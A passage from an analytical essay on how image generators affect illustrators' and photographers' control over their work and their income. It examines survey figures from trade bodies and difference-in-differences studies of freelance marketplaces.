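Photographers also make pictures by operating a machine and choosing among its outputs, and one might take 400 frames and keep six. Doctorow argues, in passages from his 2026 book collected in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, that a good portrait photographer's skill lies partly in being able to "anticipate the likely output of the machine" and in recognising happy accidents. Experienced users of image generators can learn some of these skills. When trained artists and laypeople wrote prompts for the same generator, the artists got closer to what they wanted.

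The comparison with photography works less well when something goes wrong. If a portrait is too dark, the photographer can open the aperture, knowing this will also blur the background. Someone who adds "brighter" to a prompt may get a picture of a different person. The newest editing tools have narrowed this difference a great deal, and it may eventually disappear for users who control the generator. That would not help an illustrator who receives the finished picture from a client, because she had no control over how it was made.

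Art directors are an even closer match, since they rarely draw the covers they direct. They choose among other people's pictures and ask for changes, which is roughly what an operator does. However, an art director also helps write the brief, decides whom to hire, and can reject every concept and start again. The illustrator who repairs the fox can do none of this. Having many pictures to choose from does not guarantee a feeling of control either. *Decision paralysis, lost conviction and no juniors* (Cowan, 2026) reports interviews with creative leaders inside large brands who complained of all three, though Cowan says the problems were developing before the AI tools arrived.

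Jackson Pollock, the American painter who poured and flicked paint onto canvases on the floor, is often cited as an artist who gave up control over detail. He could not have planned where each drop would land, but he chose the colours, how runny the paint was, the size of the canvas and the movements of his arm. He also watched the result build up and decided when to stop, and he denied that his paintings were accidents. An artist therefore need not decide every mark, and a count of visible decisions like the one for the fox cover cannot settle whether someone is an artist. The count also omits Pollock's decision about what to leave to chance, which the repairer of the fox did not make.

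Some artists who use AI decide for themselves whether to become operators of someone else's outputs. *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (Heer, 2026) describes a visit to Paul Freeman during his ten-week residency at Calgary's Central Library. In the mid-1990s, Freeman made collages on a photocopier, divided them into a grid and repeatedly enlarged each piece until he had a wall-sized work full of odd marks from the copier. For the residency, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with some help from ChatGPT, to build his own software, which enlarges a small image piece by piece and generates new detail at each step. When Heer met him, he was generating many variations of a scene full of insects and adjusting it in Photoshop. The software determines how most of the insects look, much as the copier determined where the marks fell, but Freeman developed the method himself about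 30 years ago.

Interalia Magazine's *If we fully engage with how generative AI works* describes *Rainbow*, an image that the American artist Trevor Paglen produced with a data set he had built and labelled himself. An artist who does this chooses the material that the model averages. The article distinguishes artists like Paglen from people who casually use AI to generate more images, but much ordinary professional work falls between the two, such as an illustrator training a model on her own woodcuts.

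Heydon (2026) argues in *The AI Artist Paradox* that a prompter cannot be the artist. If the generator is just a tool, Heydon reasons, then its developers are the artists, and people who type prompts are consumers interacting with "*someone else's* artifice". This argument is too broad. Heydon also sells a typeface whose letters can be adjusted along three axes, and a designer who sets a poster in it is using someone else's artifice too. The designer still decides the words, size, spacing and layout. The important difference between the typeface and the generator is how much each leaves the user to decide, which varies with the controls and how much work the user does.

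Practitioners who welcome the tools tend to argue that they leave artists with the best part of the job. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) predict that the "How" (the ability to draw, light or edit) will become a utility, and that only the "Why" (taste, intent and a willingness to take risks) will keep its commercial value. They want the human to be the master and the AI the servant. Woodbridge writes from experience, since he runs a studio of about fifty people that uses the major AI platforms in its productions, but he is also the one who decides what the studio makes.

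This prediction is closer to Braverman's view than it seems. Both expect the planning of creative work to separate from the carrying out, and both expect whoever does the planning to hold the power. They differ over who that will be. A studio head, an art director or an independent artist like Freeman may well keep the "Why". The illustrator who repairs an image of a fox for £200 works for someone else who decides the "Why", and she has spent years learning a "How" whose price is falling. An established illustrator might move up into direction, but a publisher that needed ten illustrators and one art director is unlikely to need eleven art directors.

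### The tool or the terms of the job

Doctorow attributes these differences more to the terms on which people use a tool than to the tool itself. He found a quotation for an article by having Whisper, an AI program, transcribe 30 hours of podcasts on his laptop while he did other work, and he checked the result against the audio. He could decide when to use the program and when to ignore it. The reading list's writer probably could not, given how much he had to produce. Doctorow compares himself and that writer to a person who enjoys cycling to work and a delivery rider with an impossible quota, who may be riding the same kind of bicycle.

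In his hospital example, radiologists read 100 X-rays a day, and the hospital buys software that gives a second opinion. The hospital could ask them to look again whenever the software disagrees, even if they then read only 98 a day. Or it could fire nine tenths of them and have the rest approve the software's diagnoses at high speed and take responsibility for its mistakes. The software is the same in both cases, but only the radiologists in the second are responsible for diagnoses they don't control.

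Braverman had made a similar point about machine tools. Numerical control, which spread through factories after the Second World War, let a program guide the cutting of metal. Machinists could have learned to write the programs and kept the whole job, but managers usually gave the programming to office staff and the machine to lower-paid operators. Braverman argued that they did this to lower costs and keep control.

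The jobs described above sort themselves in much the same way:

| Job | Does it involve a generator? | Who settles the idea? | Can the artist discard the picture and start again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman's insects | Yes | Freeman | Yes |
| Ordinary cover commission | No | The illustrator proposes, the publisher picks | Yes, at the sketching stage |
| Cover with a generated picture as a loose reference | Yes | The client suggests, the illustrator develops | Yes |
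| Repair of a generated cover | Yes | The client and the generator | No |
| Hand-painted copy of a generated picture | Yes | The customer and the generator | No |
| Inking another artist's pencil drawings for a comic | No | The writer and the penciller | No |

Artists use generators both in jobs where they can discard a picture and start again and in jobs where they can't. The inker's job shows that artists could lose that right without any AI, though an inker usually chose the trade, works with a penciller who made deliberate decisions, and is credited for the inking. The right to start again is the best single test of whether an artist is an operator, because a person who can throw the picture away is keeping each part of it by choice. The test also explains an oddity in Doctorow's account, which says that people can put more of their intent into a generated picture by writing fuller prompts,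 choosing among variants or retouching the result, even though operators also choose and retouch. Those tasks make the picture Freeman's because he is carrying out his own intention, whereas the repairer is carrying out the client's.

The right to discard a generated draft is useful only if the artist has time to replace it. The Chinese game artist who makes three concept drawings a day may have that right, but she has only a third of a day for each drawing. The employer's power over pace matters most here, and a contract that covers only who approves the picture would not protect her.

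Even so, the tool itself changes the relationship between client and illustrator. Clients could always hand an illustrator a photograph, a stock image or another artist's picture as a reference. But before 2022, a client who couldn't draw had no quick, cheap way to get a finished-looking picture of a scene he had imagined, such as a fox asleep in a library, so he seldom had one for the illustrator to correct. The generator also weakens the illustrator's bargaining position, because a client who can threaten to use the generated fox as it is has less reason to pay for a new one. The radiologists in Doctorow's example would likewise accept worse terms if the hospital could plausibly do without them. Doctorow tends to play this down because he believes that AI cannot do an artist's job and that the danger is a salesman who persuades the boss that it can. But buyers of cheap posters and menu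 photographs often need no persuading, because they have seen the generated pictures and find them good enough.

The contract terms determine whether an artist controls a particular job, but the generator can also reduce control by making it easier for clients to insist on terms that don't leave the artist in charge. An experiment could separate the two effects with three groups of illustrators. One group would get a written brief, and the other two would get the same generated fox, one under a contract that allows them to start again and the other under a contract that doesn't. If the illustrators who were free to start again still kept most of the generated picture, the generator itself would be limiting them, as the fixation studies suggest it might.

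*Errors, Not Hallucinations* (Pennisi, 2026) quotes Doctorow's advice, from the 2026 book, to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". He puts more hope in labour law and collective bargaining than in copyright, and points to the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The advice suits Ain Moses, who has an employer, better than it suits a freelance illustrator, who has to negotiate each brief separately with clients she may never work for again. For the fox cover, she could offer to treat the generated picture as a reference, with the freedom to change anything in it, and charge £500. The publisher might still prefer the repair at £200, but both would know that the extra £300 was for a picture made with that freedom.

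## Lost commissions as illustrators and photographers report them

If a publisher uses a generated cover without hiring anyone, an illustrator may never find out that she lost a commission. Trade bodies for illustrators and photographers have tried to count such losses by surveying artists. The answers leave little doubt that some clients now use generators instead of hiring, but the share of artists who report a loss ranges from 12 per cent in one survey to 58 per cent in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked and who chose to answer.

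### Illustrators in Britain and Germany

In the autumn of 2026 the Association of Illustrators (AOI) published a survey of 549 illustrators. Forty-six per cent said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (新京报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of an article in the British trade magazine The Bookseller. The share rose by 14 percentage points, an increase of almost half, although *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), an article on a Brazilian comics site, gives the increase as 14 per cent.

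More than half of the 549 respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the past 12 months. Of those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more, so the typical loss was between £2,500 and £5,000. *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, an article by Doran, the chief executive of the Association of Photographers, gives a higher figure for 2025, an average of £9,262 each. But a few people who lose large contracts can pull an average far above what most people lost, so the two figures don't show that losses shrank.

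Sixty per cent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, against 36 per cent of the others. The overall figure was 46 per cent, which implies that about 42 per cent of respondents put themselves in the first group. If 20 per cent had done so, with the same rates of lost work in each group, the overall figure would have been 41 per cent. It therefore depends on the mix of people who answered, which the AOI could do little to control.

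*AI and the Future of Illustration*, the public invitation to the survey from the Association of Illustrators (AOI), asked readers to share it with illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. Before the first question, the AOI listed effects some illustrators were already seeing, such as reduced fees and shorter deadlines, and said it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. It also invited responses from people whom AI had not affected. Even so, as with the Carnegie Mellon survey, artists with complaints were probably more likely to respond, which would push the 46 per cent upwards.

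The same bias was presumably present in 2025, which would make the rise more informative than the level. But 新京报 reports that the 2025 sample was 5,000 people, nine times as many as in 2026. If that is right, illustrators with losses to report may have made up more of the smaller group, and some of the rise would come from a change in who answered. The question, as reported, also has no time limit. An illustrator who lost one job in 2023 can answer yes every year afterwards, so the share would rise even if illustrators lost no more work to AI each year than before. If the two groups are comparable, about one in five of those with no loss by 2025 had one by the following autumn.

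The oldest of the British figures comes from the Society of Authors, whose members include illustrators. The Society surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024, and a quarter of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to AI, according to the press release reprinted in Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*. WritersServices gives the number of respondents as 787, about one for every 16 members. Only some of them were illustrators, so the quarter may represent a few dozen people.

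In January 2026 the Society, the AOI and three other organisations launched *Brave New World?*, a joint report on what generative AI has done to creative workers. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* quotes the report as saying that 26 per cent of the Society's illustrators had seen commissions cancelled or redirected, and 37 per cent had seen their earnings fall because of AI. The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* notes that the report compiles surveys from 2023 to 2025. The report's figures of 26 per cent for illustrators and 36 per cent for translators are so close to the "quarter" and "third" reported in January 2024 that they probably come from the same survey. Reading them as 2026 figures would give the impression that illustrators' losses have been stable, when the AOI's figures suggest they have grown.

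*Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025), an online survey by the Illustratoren Organisation, received answers from 856 German illustrators, nearly all of them members of the organisation, between June and September 2025. Sixty-three per cent said they felt the effects of image generators, up from 23 per cent in 2023. This figure cannot be compared with the AOI's 46 per cent, because "feeling the effects" is much broader than losing a commission and could include receiving a generated brief from a client. The survey is useful mainly for showing the change over two years, because the questionnaire was nearly the same both times.

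### Photographers

The Association of Photographers (AOP) repeated its survey of members in January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that about 600 of some 3,000 members responded. Fifty-eight per cent said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, the same share as a year earlier, but the average reported loss rose by 142 per cent, from about £14,400 to £34,900. The AOP's press release *Brave New World?* (2026) mistakenly gives this as "income is down by 142%", but the figure is the increase in losses, and income cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

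PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that respondents' income rose by 10 per cent over the year. For any one person, that rise is hard to reconcile with the reported losses. Suppose a photographer earned £50,000 in the first year and £55,000 in the second, and says AI cost her £34,900. If that figure is right, she would have earned £89,900 without AI, 80 per cent more than the year before. She more likely filled some of the empty days with other jobs and did not subtract that income from her loss. The people with large losses may also be different from the people whose income rose, and photographers who have left the trade no longer answer the survey.

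The average loss probably comes from very few people. PetaPixel prints the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but judging by the dollar figure, it should be about £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average of £34,900 gives 29. If the total is the sum of the losses photographers reported, only 29 of them gave an amount, although about 348 said they had lost work. With so few answers, one or two advertising photographers who lost large campaigns could account for much of the rise since 2025.

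This matters because campaigners multiply the average to get a figure for everyone. Doran arrived at £43.2 million for the AOP's whole membership in 2025, and PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) at £104.7 million a year later. The 2026 total depends heavily on how many people lost that much:

| Who lost £34,900 on average | Number | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who seem to have given an amount | 29 | £1.0 million |
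| All respondents who said they had lost work | 348 | £12.1 million |
| The same share, 58 per cent, of all members | 1,740 | £60.7 million |
| Every member | 3,000 | £104.7 million |

The bottom row can't be right, because it assigns a loss to the 42 per cent who reported none, and because the AOP's members include students, assistants, agents and affiliated businesses as well as photographers.

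A similar problem affects the widely quoted 65 per cent fall in the number of commissioned images that members licensed. PhotoWorkout gives totals of roughly 1.8 million images in 2025 and 628,000 in 2026, which is a fall of 65 per cent. Videomaker gives averages of 10,500 and 4,800 images per person, a fall of 54 per cent. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 171 photographers in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the drop seems to have occurred because fewer people answered the question. A fall of 54 per cent would still be severe if the people who answered in 2026 do the same kind of work as those who answered in 2025.

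Accounts of the 58 per cent figure also differ. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reports that the share rose from 30 per cent in September 2024 to 58 per cent in February 2025. Doran's article describes the same change as an increase of 21 per cent, which added to 30 would give 51. The discrepancy may arise because the Association of Photographers (AOP) asked about more than one kind of harm. The AOP has described the 58 per cent of February 2025 as photographers "affected" by generative AI, and The Independent used the same word when it reported on *Brave New World?*. But in a February 2026 talk, reported in London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*, Doran said that 58 per cent had lost work in both years. If the question was whether a member had ever lost work, an unchanged share would mean that AI was taking more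 work from the same photographers and reaching hardly any new ones. If it was about the past year, different photographers could have lost work each year.

### What 600 answers say about 3,000 members

About 2,400 AOP members did not respond. If none of them had lost work to AI, the 348 who said they had would be the only ones, and the share of the whole membership would be 348 out of 3,000, or 11.6 per cent. If all 2,400 had, it would be 2,748 out of 3,000, or 91.6 per cent. Nobody believes either extreme, but the survey alone cannot rule out anything in between. The share for all members is

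p = 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × q

where q is the unknown share among those who did not answer. The 58 per cent holds for everyone only if q is also 58 per cent. If silent members were half as likely to have lost work, q would be 29 per cent and p about 35 per cent.

Survey reports often give a margin of error, which would be about four points either way for 600 people. That margin accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, but these 600 people chose to respond. More replies would shrink the margin without making the sample more typical, unless some came from members who usually ignore such surveys.

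The AOP could narrow the range at little cost. Because it has a list of its members, it could telephone 100 randomly chosen members who did not respond and ask them the single question about lost work. If all 100 answered and 30 said yes, p would be about 36 per cent, with a margin of roughly seven points either way. The range would then be about 14 points wide instead of 80. The AOI cannot do the same with its survey, because it shared an open link and has no list of the illustrators who saw it but did not respond.

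### One lost job or a tenth of a year's income

Two Japanese surveys of income produced much lower figures than the British ones. The Freelance League of Japan ran one online in October 2025. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, which cites the Japan Times, reports that 24,991 people responded, including manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers. Of these, 9.3 per cent said they had lost between 10 and 50 per cent of their income because of generative AI over the previous year, and 2.7 per cent said they had lost more than half.

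The Nikkei newspaper and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 creators, including illustrators and webtoon artists, in March and April 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 per cent said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, 9 per cent said their income had increased, and 49 per cent saw no change.

The difference between 12 and 22 per cent is too large to be chance, even though the Nikkei survey had only 300 respondents. The Nikkei survey seems to count any fall in income, whereas the League's 12 per cent counts only losses of a tenth or more. The Nikkei survey also took place about six months later and was aimed at visual creators, while the League's respondents probably included people in trades that image generators do not affect. The two surveys are closer on severe losses. A fifth of the Nikkei respondents whose income fell said their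 sales had dropped by half or more. That is about 4 per cent of everyone asked, or only about 13 people, compared with 2.7 per cent in the League's survey.

The League's sample is by far the largest of any survey here, but its size does not make it the most representative. Nearly 89 per cent of its respondents saw generative AI as a threat to their livelihood. If worried people were more likely to take part, the true share with a large loss of income is probably below 12 per cent.

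| Survey | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 787 authors, some of them illustrators | 25% of illustrators had lost work |
| Illustratoren Organisation | June to September 2025 | 856 illustrators | 63% felt the effects of image generators |
| Freelance League of Japan | October 2025 | 24,991 creative workers | 12% lost a tenth or more of their income in a year |
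| AOP | January 2026 | About 600 members | 58% had lost commissioned work |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association | March and April 2026 | About 300 visual creators | 22% lost income in a year |
| AOI | 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% had lost work because a client chose AI |

The British and Japanese results can both be accurate. For example, an illustrator who draws 30 pictures a year at £500 each earns £15,000. If a client uses a generator for one of those pictures instead, she belongs in the AOI's 46 per cent. But her income falls by only about 3 per cent, and she would have to lose three of the 30 jobs to be among the League's 12 per cent. When a survey counts anyone who has lost a single job, most of the many people it counts may have lost little. The AOI's estimates of the sums lost are therefore more informative than its headline figure, although they leave out everyone who could not name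 an amount.

Income data from surveys that don't ask about AI are mixed. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* summarises a survey of 1,500 illustrators by the directory Hireillo. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers, and more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. These findings may be connected, because when struggling full-timers take other jobs and illustrate part-time, the median for the remaining full-timers rises even if none of them earns more. Income figures that cover only people who are still full-time professionals, like the AOP's 10 per cent rise, can leave out the worst cases in the same way.

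### Why a lost commission is hard to attribute

Artists sometimes know that they lost work to an image generator, as when a publisher tells its regular illustrator that it generated this year's covers. Photographers also know when they lose a pitch to an AI proposal. Doran said in her February 2026 talk that AOP members, most of whom work in advertising, design and editorial photography, are sometimes asked to pitch against one.

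Most clients who don't hire an illustrator never get in touch, so they give no reason. One illustrator told Creative Boom that people used to message him constantly about album covers, beer labels and merchandise, but that over the past year "it's been a ghost town". Another, Tom Parsons, got tired of potential clients who stopped replying and became an art teacher. Either man's clients may have turned to generators, but they may also have had less money, hired a cheaper illustrator or moved to a different style. According to 新京报, the AOI warns in its report against blaming AI for everything, because illustrators also face a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets. By contrast, Paul Ryding, quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, had his best year in 25 years as a freelancer and was turning projects down.

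An illustrator filling in a survey has to guess how much work she has lost to AI. For example, she might have had 20 commissions at £500 each last year and 14 this year. Two clients told her they had used a generator, and she spotted a generated picture on a third client's packaging. The other three did not come back. She could honestly put her loss to AI at £1,000, £1,500 or £3,000. One AOP member reported that turnover was down by more than 60 per cent, "so £50K – £100K", but admitted that it was hard to quantify. The AOP quoted the whole drop as an example of AI's effect.

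Illustrators' guesses about how many commissions they have lost can also be too low. An illustrator cannot count the publisher that would have found her portfolio this year but generated its cover instead, and a graduate who never gets a first commission has no lost client to report. Illustrators also don't hear about it when staff designers consider hiring someone but generate the picture in-house.

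Adding up individual losses can also overstate the total in two ways. If three photographers pitch for a £30,000 campaign and the client decides to generate the pictures, all three can truthfully say that they lost a £30,000 job to AI. Their answers add up to £90,000, but only one of them would have got the work. In other cases, a client may never have intended to hire anyone. If a small brewery that generates a label would otherwise have used a stock picture or a friend's drawing, an illustrator who used to work for breweries and sees the label as a lost commission has lost nothing.

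Surveys could reduce guesswork by asking separately about losses that a client confirmed, losses that the artist inferred from a generated picture, and clients who stopped getting in touch. The AOI partly did this by limiting its estimates of money lost to people who knew they had lost work to AI. A rise in confirmed losses from one year to the next would be much stronger evidence of displacement than a rise in the total.

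### Replacement, lower fees and shorter deadlines

Artists in different countries most often complain of being replaced by AI, though their figures differ. Of the reasons respondents to the Nikkei survey gave for lower income, 40 per cent were that clients had cut orders and used AI for the work, and 24 per cent were that competitors used it. An illustrator in their forties said that AI could do a four-hour task in less than a tenth of the time, and that companies had begun to use it for generic icons and simple designs. Artists can also lose jobs to other people who use AI, as the Bangladeshi logo designers who undercut each other found.

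Many of the artists who kept their clients faced worse terms. In the AOI survey, 31 per cent had been pressured to accept lower fees and 27 per cent had faced shorter deadlines. Similarly, a third of artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey, which drew on a very different network, said that clients or employers expected work sooner. The Decoder reports that Japanese creators who lost income also described shorter deadlines and lower fees, often along with demands to use AI tools.

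Illustrators can lose income to lower fees as well as to replacement. If an illustrator has ten jobs at £500 each and clients replace two of them, she loses £1,000. If clients then pay 10 per cent less for the other eight, she loses another £400 and ends up with £3,600 of her original £5,000. A survey that asks only about lost work would record the two missing jobs but not the lower fees for the other eight.

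The AOI also asked illustrators about generated pictures in the work they still received. Sixty-two per cent had been sent one in a brief or a moodboard, a collection of pictures that shows the look a client wants, and thirty-six per cent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Copying and repair work therefore extends well beyond a few listings on freelance sites, at least among illustrators who answer surveys about AI. The thirty-six per cent figure does not show how often each illustrator received such requests or how much of their income came from them.

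Freelancers seem to be losing more than employees. Throughout 2024, Queen Mary University of London worked with British creative unions and freelancer associations, holding workshops and surveys with 335 people. In the university's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, freelancers and the self-employed reported less job security and lower earnings, and women reported greater losses of revenue and flexibility than men. Workers were often asked to review AI output instead of making something original, which they said had lowered the price of their work. Some also said that AI had made them more productive and helped them learn. The participants came from many creative trades, with translation among the worst hit, so the study gives no rate of loss for illustrators or photographers.

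German illustrators' answers suggest that work can become scarce without prices falling. More than half had raised their hourly rate or planned to, and more had raised it than in 2023. Yet they worked an average of 29 hours a week, and 58 per cent wanted to do more illustration. They most often named a shortage of orders as the obstacle.

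## Measured effects on freelance jobs and on employment

Economists have tried to replace artists' guesses about lost work with counts, mostly from the records of online freelance marketplaces. A client who generates a picture instead of hiring an artist posts one fewer job, so a drop in posts includes losses that artists never hear about, along with losses unrelated to AI. On one large marketplace, clients posted less design work in the year after image generators appeared, but they also posted less data entry and audio work.

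### Separating the generators from the slump

Economists deal with this problem through difference-in-differences, the method Zhou and Lee applied to an art-sharing site. Here it compares work that image generators might replace with work that they can't do:

effect = (design after − design before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a marketplace carried 1,000 design posts a month before the launch and 700 afterwards, while data-entry posts fell from 1,000 to 800. The estimated effect is −300 − (−200), or −100 posts a month. Researchers using this method would attribute 200 of the 300 missing design posts to the slump and 100 to the generators.

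This answer is right only if design would also have lost 200 posts without image generators. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, so researchers check whether the two kinds of work moved together before the launch. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven. For example, if rising interest rates in 2022 led young companies to put off a new logo but not their data entry, the two could have moved together until that summer and then diverged for reasons unrelated to Midjourney.

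The comparison jobs must also be ones that generative AI doesn't affect. If clients stopped hiring people for data entry because ChatGPT could do it, subtracting that decline from the decline in design jobs would understate the effect of image generators.

Three studies have used the method on image work in freelance marketplaces. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) covers 1.22 million job posts from an unnamed global marketplace, selected from 1.39 million because they offered a fixed price and met other criteria. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) follows 80,993 freelancers on Upwork. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about the effect of ChatGPT on 1.6 million jobs, but examines image work in an appendix.

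| Study | What it counts | Period | Start of "after" | Comparison group | Change in image work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | July 2021 to July 2023 | 20 July 2022 | Data entry, video and audio services | Graphic design −18.5%, 3D modelling −15.6% |
| Hui and colleagues | Each freelancer's jobs and earnings per month | January 2022 to April 2023 | After April 2022 | Freelancers in other fields, except writing | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
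| Liu and colleagues, short period | Job posts | September 2021 to November 2022 | July 2022 | Work with little exposure to language models | No clear change (−0.2%) |
| Liu and colleagues, full period | Job posts | September 2021 to August 2023 | December 2022 | The same | No clear change (−5%) |

The measured effects range from zero to nearly a fifth. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things and compared them with different baselines.

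### The choice of comparison group

Demirci and colleagues estimate the effect for all categories of work, 61 countries and two years of weeks at once:

log(posts) = β × (image work × after launch) + usual level for that category and country + level for that week + error

The number β is the difference-in-differences. Logs are convenient here because they turn percentage changes into subtractions. A change of −0.36, for example, means that posts fell to e^−0.36, or about 0.70, of their earlier level, which is a fall of 30 per cent. The averages that the researchers publish for each category are enough to do the calculation by hand:

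| Category | Log of posts before | Log of posts after | Change | Fall in graphic design relative to this category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 10% |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 20% |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 25% |

Graphic design fell by about 10 per cent compared with data entry (−0.36 − (−0.25) = −0.11) and by 25 per cent compared with audio services. The average change in the three comparison categories is −0.15. Compared with that average, graphic design fell by about 19 per cent, close to the published 18.5 per cent, which is therefore an average of three quite different results.

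Each comparison has weaknesses. Software was already taking over some data entry, so comparing design with it may understate the effect. Comparing design with video may overstate the effect, because demand for video may have been growing for other reasons. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a later report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. Audio services made up only about 1 per cent of posts, so a small country would have had none in many weeks.

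Those empty weeks also distort the percentages. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers commonly add one to every count before taking logs, and Demirci and colleagues presumably did too. Halving the number of posts from 100 to 50 then changes the log by 0.68, but halving it from two to one changes it by only 0.41. This makes declines in small categories look smaller than they are. All three comparison categories are smaller than graphic design, so design's decline looks worse by comparison. When Demirci and colleagues used a model that works with the counts themselves, the estimated fall was about 12 per cent for both graphic design and 3D modelling.

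The researchers also give each category's share of all posts, and these shares are hard to reconcile with a large fall in graphic design. Graphic design rose from 22.2 to 24.3 per cent of posts after the generators arrived, while the three comparison categories together rose from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent, so graphic design shrank by only about 1 per cent relative to them. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the main estimate weights every country equally, so a steep fall in many small markets can outweigh a mild one in the countries that post most of the jobs. However, Demirci and colleagues report that their result held when they pooled the countries.

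The researchers checked their assumptions more thoroughly than most. Job posts for design and for the comparison categories moved together before July 2022, and tests using made-up launch dates found no effect. But their measure of uncertainty rests on just five categories of work, too few for the usual formulas to be reliable. The evidence on 3D modelling is weaker than that on graphic design, since one of their four methods put the fall at about 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Using only data from before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, they still found a 15 per cent fall in graphic design posts. A drop of that size within about four months seems fast for tools that most clients had barely tried, which suggests that something else was also reducing design work.

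*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), the version of the study published in *Management Science*, keeps the estimate of a 17 per cent fall in job posts for image work as a whole. It adds that the fall in posts for writing and coding increased competition among freelancers, and that the remaining jobs in those fields were more complex and better paid.

### Posts, jobs and the freelancers who get them

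Clients on the marketplace that Demirci and colleagues studied sometimes hired for as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. Hui and colleagues instead measured how many jobs freelancers started and how much they earned. After April 2022, freelancers who sold design, image editing or art on Upwork got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than others on the site. The Brookings article on such marketplaces is Hui and Reshef's summary of this research, so it is not independent evidence.

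The fall of 2.1 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 18.5 per cent figure because the two are on different scales. The average freelancer in the sample started a job only once every two or three months, so most monthly counts are zero. Hui and colleagues used a function that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. With so many zeros, the result is not a true percentage change in jobs.

Hui and colleagues report a 2 per cent fall in writers' jobs after ChatGPT, but their other figures imply a larger one. The chance of a writer starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level, and those who did find work took 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these changes would reduce the total number of jobs to 0.90 × 0.953, or about 0.86, of what it was, a fall of 14 per cent. Hui and colleagues say the results for image work are largely similar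 to those for writing, so the real fall in designers' jobs was probably also well above 2 per cent, and much closer to the estimates from job posts.

The dates probably lower the estimate. Hui and colleagues start the "after" period when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, but Demirci and colleagues date public access to the main image generators to between July and September. The "after" period therefore includes several months when few clients could have used one. The early start also leaves only about four months of 2022 to check that designers and other freelancers had been following parallel trends. From December 2022, ChatGPT may also have reduced work for programmers and others in the comparison group.

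Hui and colleagues also tested whether the best freelancers fared better, based on their past jobs, past earnings, the level of skill that past clients had asked for, a "Top Rated" badge, success rate and hourly price. None of these measures protected freelancers, and designers and artists with higher past earnings lost more jobs. Hui and colleagues report that each additional 1 per cent of past earnings went with a further 1.1 per cent fall in jobs, but this can't be right, because someone who had earned twice as much would then have lost all their work. The 1.1 per cent probably applies to an increase of one in the natural log of earnings, which means earnings about 2.7 times as high.

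Less skilled freelancers may have used AI to catch up, or established freelancers may have kept their prices while clients gained a cheap alternative. Hui and colleagues could not choose between these explanations because they could not observe who used AI or what jobs clients had posted. Their sample also includes only people who still had a profile in April 2023. If the freelancers who had closed their accounts by then were mainly weaker ones, the weaker group would look more resilient than it was.

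### The study that found no clear effect

Liu and colleagues found that image work hardly changed compared with work that has little to do with language models. With the same method, they found that job posts in fields such as writing and coding fell by about a fifth after ChatGPT's launch, so the method could detect large losses.

"No clear effect" does not rule out a moderate one. For the months up to November 2022, the data are consistent with anything from an 8 per cent fall in image posts to an 8 per cent rise. For the full period, the range is from an 11 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. The full-period estimate also counts July to November 2022 as "before", although clients could already use image generators. Any losses in those months lower the starting point and make the later fall look smaller.

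A difference in platform probably doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues' results differ from those of Demirci and colleagues. One team recorded 2,712 different skill tags and the other 2,719 over nearly the same two years, which suggests that both used data from the same marketplace. But they sorted the jobs differently. Liu and colleagues separated out every combination of skills that included an image-related tag, then grouped these combinations into narrow submarkets. A website job that also asked for Photoshop could have been counted as image work, and a tiny submarket would count as much as logo design.

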